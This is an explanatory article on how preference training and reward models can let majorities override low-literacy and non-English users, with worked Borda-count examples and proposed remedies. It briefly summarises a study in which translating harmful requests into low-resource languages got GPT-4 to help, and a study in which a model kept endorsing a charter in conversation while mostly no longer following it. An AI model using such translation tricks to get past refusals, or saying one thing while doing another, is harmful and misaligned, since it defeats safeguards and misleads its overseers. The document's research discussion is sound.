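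A machine that applies one criterion to every answer is also about the easiest rater to learn from. The test shows that the set of answers offered to raters limits what a model can learn, but not that people would like the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues expect later work with the human choices in Community Alignment to be a better test.

The method also depends on someone knowing how the answers should differ. Like OpenAI's sample answers, answers that reflect a range of values would not help the woman with the sick buffalo. A developer would have to request an answer that begins with the question of whether the animal is eating, and would probably need fieldwork to think of that question.

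Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. All participants still needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. In India, 82 per cent had completed post-secondary education, and 15 per cent had secondary schooling or less. Participants over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers published subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. They also left physical health out of the requests they prepared, so questions about a feverish child would appear only if participants raised them.

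### One score for everybody

Suppose the sample answers are varied enough. Developers then usually fit a reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer *a* a score *u(a)* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

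The formula gives each answer one score, whoever is judging it. If 70 per cent of ratings favour *a*, the score is the same whether everyone slightly prefers *a* or 30 per cent of people cannot use *a* at all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that a reward model fitted to mixed groups ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

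Fitting a reward model stops when each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters see every pair equally often, so real reward models rank answers by their number of wins only approximately.

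### How readers can outvote listeners

In a hypothetical example, raters rank three replies to a farmer's question: a detailed text, a short spoken answer and a refusal. A share *p* of the raters read well and prefer the replies in that order. The rest have low literacy. They rank the spoken answer first, the refusal second because they then at least know to ask elsewhere, and the text last because they cannot use it.

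Text beats each of the other two with probability *p*, so its total is 2*p*. Speech beats text with probability 1 − *p* and always beats the refusal, so its total is 2 − *p*. The refusal beats only text, and only among low-literacy raters, so its total is 1 − *p*. Dividing each total by two gives the average chance of winning and doesn't change the order.

| Low-literacy share of raters | Text | Speech | Refusal | Highest score |
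|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Speech |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | Text |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Text |

Text scores higher than speech when 2*p* is greater than 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. When fewer than a third of raters have low literacy, the reward model gives its highest score to the answer those raters rank last.

Here the Borda count favours them more than a majority vote would. At 40 per cent, they would lose a vote between text and speech, but speech gets the higher Borda score. *Differential Voting* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a single pair of answers, where the Bradley–Terry formula follows the majority, and many answers, where it behaves like a Borda count.

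The outcome therefore depends on what else the raters compare. If developers leave out refusals, low-literacy raters need half of the votes to win. If developers include a second, similar refusal, a quarter is enough, because all raters prefer speech to both refusals, while those who cannot read the text prefer both refusals to it. A developer could change the result this way without noticing.

Choices also show which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose a good reader values text at 10 points and speech at 9, while a low-literacy user values text at 0 and speech at 10. If one user in ten has low literacy, speech is slightly better on average, at 9.1 points to 9 for text. The reward model still scores text much higher, because nine in ten users choose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for university applicants, most of whom are well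 off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little reading but may leave others unable to afford college.

They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. Even if one could, giving more weight to strong feelings is risky, because people with extreme views feel strongly too. The usual method works well if disagreement is only random noise that affects every answer alike.

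A reward model can also avoid the error if the request reveals who is asking. If low-literacy raters judge answers to spoken questions in Gujarati, the model can learn a separate ranking for such questions. But the request no longer reveals who is asking when a nephew types it for his aunt, as helpers often do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the final model depends both on the scores and on how likely the model was to give each answer before this training. If the original model almost never gave answers short enough to remember, a high score may not make them common.

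### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Developers build a chatbot by first pretraining a model on huge amounts of text, then using supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate sample answers. They usually train it on preferences after that.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compared models' internal activations for preferred and rejected answers. On standard datasets, the average activations for the two kinds of answer were up to 40 per cent further apart after the later stages of training. On PRISM, grouped by participants' location and age, a pretrained Llama model separated the two kinds of answer, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the finished version.

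This suggests that training can make a model worse at recognising what some groups prefer. But the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning or preference training was responsible, and the published example uses a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. PRISM's answers also came from chatbots, so a finished chatbot may not distinguish well between them.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through both later stages of training. They asked each model 550 questions on contested subjects, adapted from PRISM, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on real conversations with an older ChatGPT model raised one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on artificial examples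 instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody had chosen them for the views on immigration they contained.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values and differed in length or tone, the same problem Zhang and colleagues found at the sampling stage. Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation increased one model's support for immigration by 53 points, while another common method, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, hardly changed that support. The same preferences can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on which method an engineer chooses.

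Something similar may be true of much larger models. Google DeepMind researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and found the resulting models remarkably similar to the finished products on safety tests. They warn against assuming the same of other companies' models. The tests covered behaviour such as cheating and needless refusals, but did not measure whose preferences the models met.

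If this pattern holds, a project with little influence over training might achieve more by supplying good sample conversations than by ranking answers. Fieldworkers could script a call in which the assistant asks how long the buffalo has been eating poorly, and a developer could add many such calls to the fine-tuning data.

### When later training contradicts a rule

Later training can also override what a model learns early. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour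 profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

The researchers also tested rules that the documents covered but the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The model followed these rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without the documents. But the documents included examples of models following these rules, and the improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced the examples with descriptions. A developer who adopts a written principle would therefore do well to include examples of it.

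Other studies found that the effects of early training last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on more favourable text about AI still behaved better after identical later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much more robust. Baines and colleagues themselves cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which effects survived reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible if what models learn early tends to survive later training that doesn't address it, but can be lost when later training contradicts it.

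Contradictions between rounds of training are likely for low-literacy users. A company might train its model to keep spoken answers short, then train it on the choices of office workers who like detail. The second round could undo the first rule without anyone deciding to drop it. The model trained on the American public's principles had lower bias scores, which shows that collected preferences can affect behaviour, but Anthropic tested it straight after training. A developer would have to repeat such tests after every later round to check that the effect lasted.

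### From English to other languages and to speech

Most preference data is in English, so its value to a Gujarati speaker depends on how well the trained behaviour carries over to other languages, which varies by behaviour. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), Xiaochen Li and colleagues trained models only on English examples of toxic and harmless text. One model's chance of producing a toxic continuation fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent on average across 17 languages. The effect carried over best to languages whose sentences the model represented much like their English equivalents, so languages the model knows poorly probably benefit less.

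In an earlier study, refusals of dangerous requests carried over less well to other languages. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that the model almost never helped with a set of harmful requests in English. When they translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, at least one translation worked for 79 per cent of the requests. GPT-4 is now old, and developers have since worked on this weakness.

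A model's values can also shift between languages. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the 21 models gave broadly similar answers in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi. Some Hindi speakers may prefer the second answer, but the difference seems to be a side effect of training rather than anyone's decision. Hindi also has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of written text, so results for Hindi are weak evidence about Gormati.

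Galatolo and Beloucif found that models hold some usable information even in less common languages. A simple classifier that used a model's internal numbers could tell positive from negative posts at least 70 per cent of the time in most of the African languages they tested, but only about 60 per cent in Amharic. This is only a hopeful sign, because recognising a positive post is much easier than knowing what advice a farmer would want.

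A rater who reads two answers may well choose the one with headings and a numbered list, which is tiresome to hear over a phone. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), Hyundong Cho and colleagues had people listen to pairs of answers instead and collected about 20,000 preferences. Combining training on these preferences with instructions to write for the ear produced answers that listeners liked at least as much as the original model's in about three-quarters of comparisons. The study was in English, but the method suits people who cannot read, and it does not require them to explain their choices.

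### What each remedy needs to know about the user

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a majority from deciding for everyone. They require different information, some of it during training and some when the woman with the buffalo calls.

| Remedy | Needed in training | Needed about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Each rater's group | Her group |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Each rater's group, or enough data to infer it | Nothing |
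| A range of scores for each answer | No group labels | Nothing |
| Personalisation | Many choices from each of many raters | Her own past choices |
| Instructions at the time of use | Nothing extra | Something about her situation |

With separate reward models, readers would get text and listeners speech, which is the best result in the example. But the system has to identify her correctly, and a mistake could leave her worse off than a compromise would. Each group also needs its own data. To reduce the amount of labelling people must do, Galatolo and Beloucif propose training a small classifier on 100 to 500 labelled pairs from a group, then using it to label tens of thousands more. This worked better than training directly on the same few labels. However, they tested it on standard datasets, not with a group that existing models serve badly. For one small model, the classifier agreed with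 the datasets' original labels between 58 and 75 per cent of the time, and some of those labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the answer that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2024. If each group in the example gives its favourite answer two points, its second choice one and its last choice none, speech gets one point from the readers and two from the listeners. Text and the refusal each get nothing from one group, so speech wins even if only one rater in a hundred has low literacy. The system doesn't need to know who is calling. But a tiny group can overrule everyone else, which would tempt organised campaigns to pose as such a group.

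Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Answers that raters disagree about get a wide range, and a cautious developer could choose the answer whose low end is highest. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With the cautious rule this fell to 13 per cent, and the model judged helpfulness almost as well as before. The method needs no personal data, but it can show only that people disagree, not which people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just choices between two. OpenAI's participants ranked four, so their data meets that requirement. Recording which choices came from the same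 person would also help.

Personalisation would avoid assigning her to a group, but learning from her choices takes time. The median participant in Community Alignment had 26 conversations, and a farmer who calls when an animal is sick might need years to reach that number. On a shared phone, the system would learn a mixture of her preferences and her in-laws'. It would also have to store her history, which she may have more reason to fear than a badly worded answer. If she has learned to expect little from officials, the system would adapt to those low expectations too.

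Developers also need to check any of these remedies group by group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer a certain answer. A model that reverses the two groups still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. They also distinguish matching how often a population prefers each answer from adapting to a particular perspective. In the example of the callers, a model that only matched the proportions might send text to nine in ten callers at random, including nine in ten of those who cannot read it.

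Instructions need the least information about individual users. The operator of a telephone line knows that every caller is listening, and can tell the model to use two short sentences and offer to repeat them without knowing a caller's name, schooling or past calls. The operator can't know whether a particular caller wants to hear about appealing a missed payment, since callers will differ. The assistant can mention that an appeal is possible and ask if the caller would like to know how to make one.
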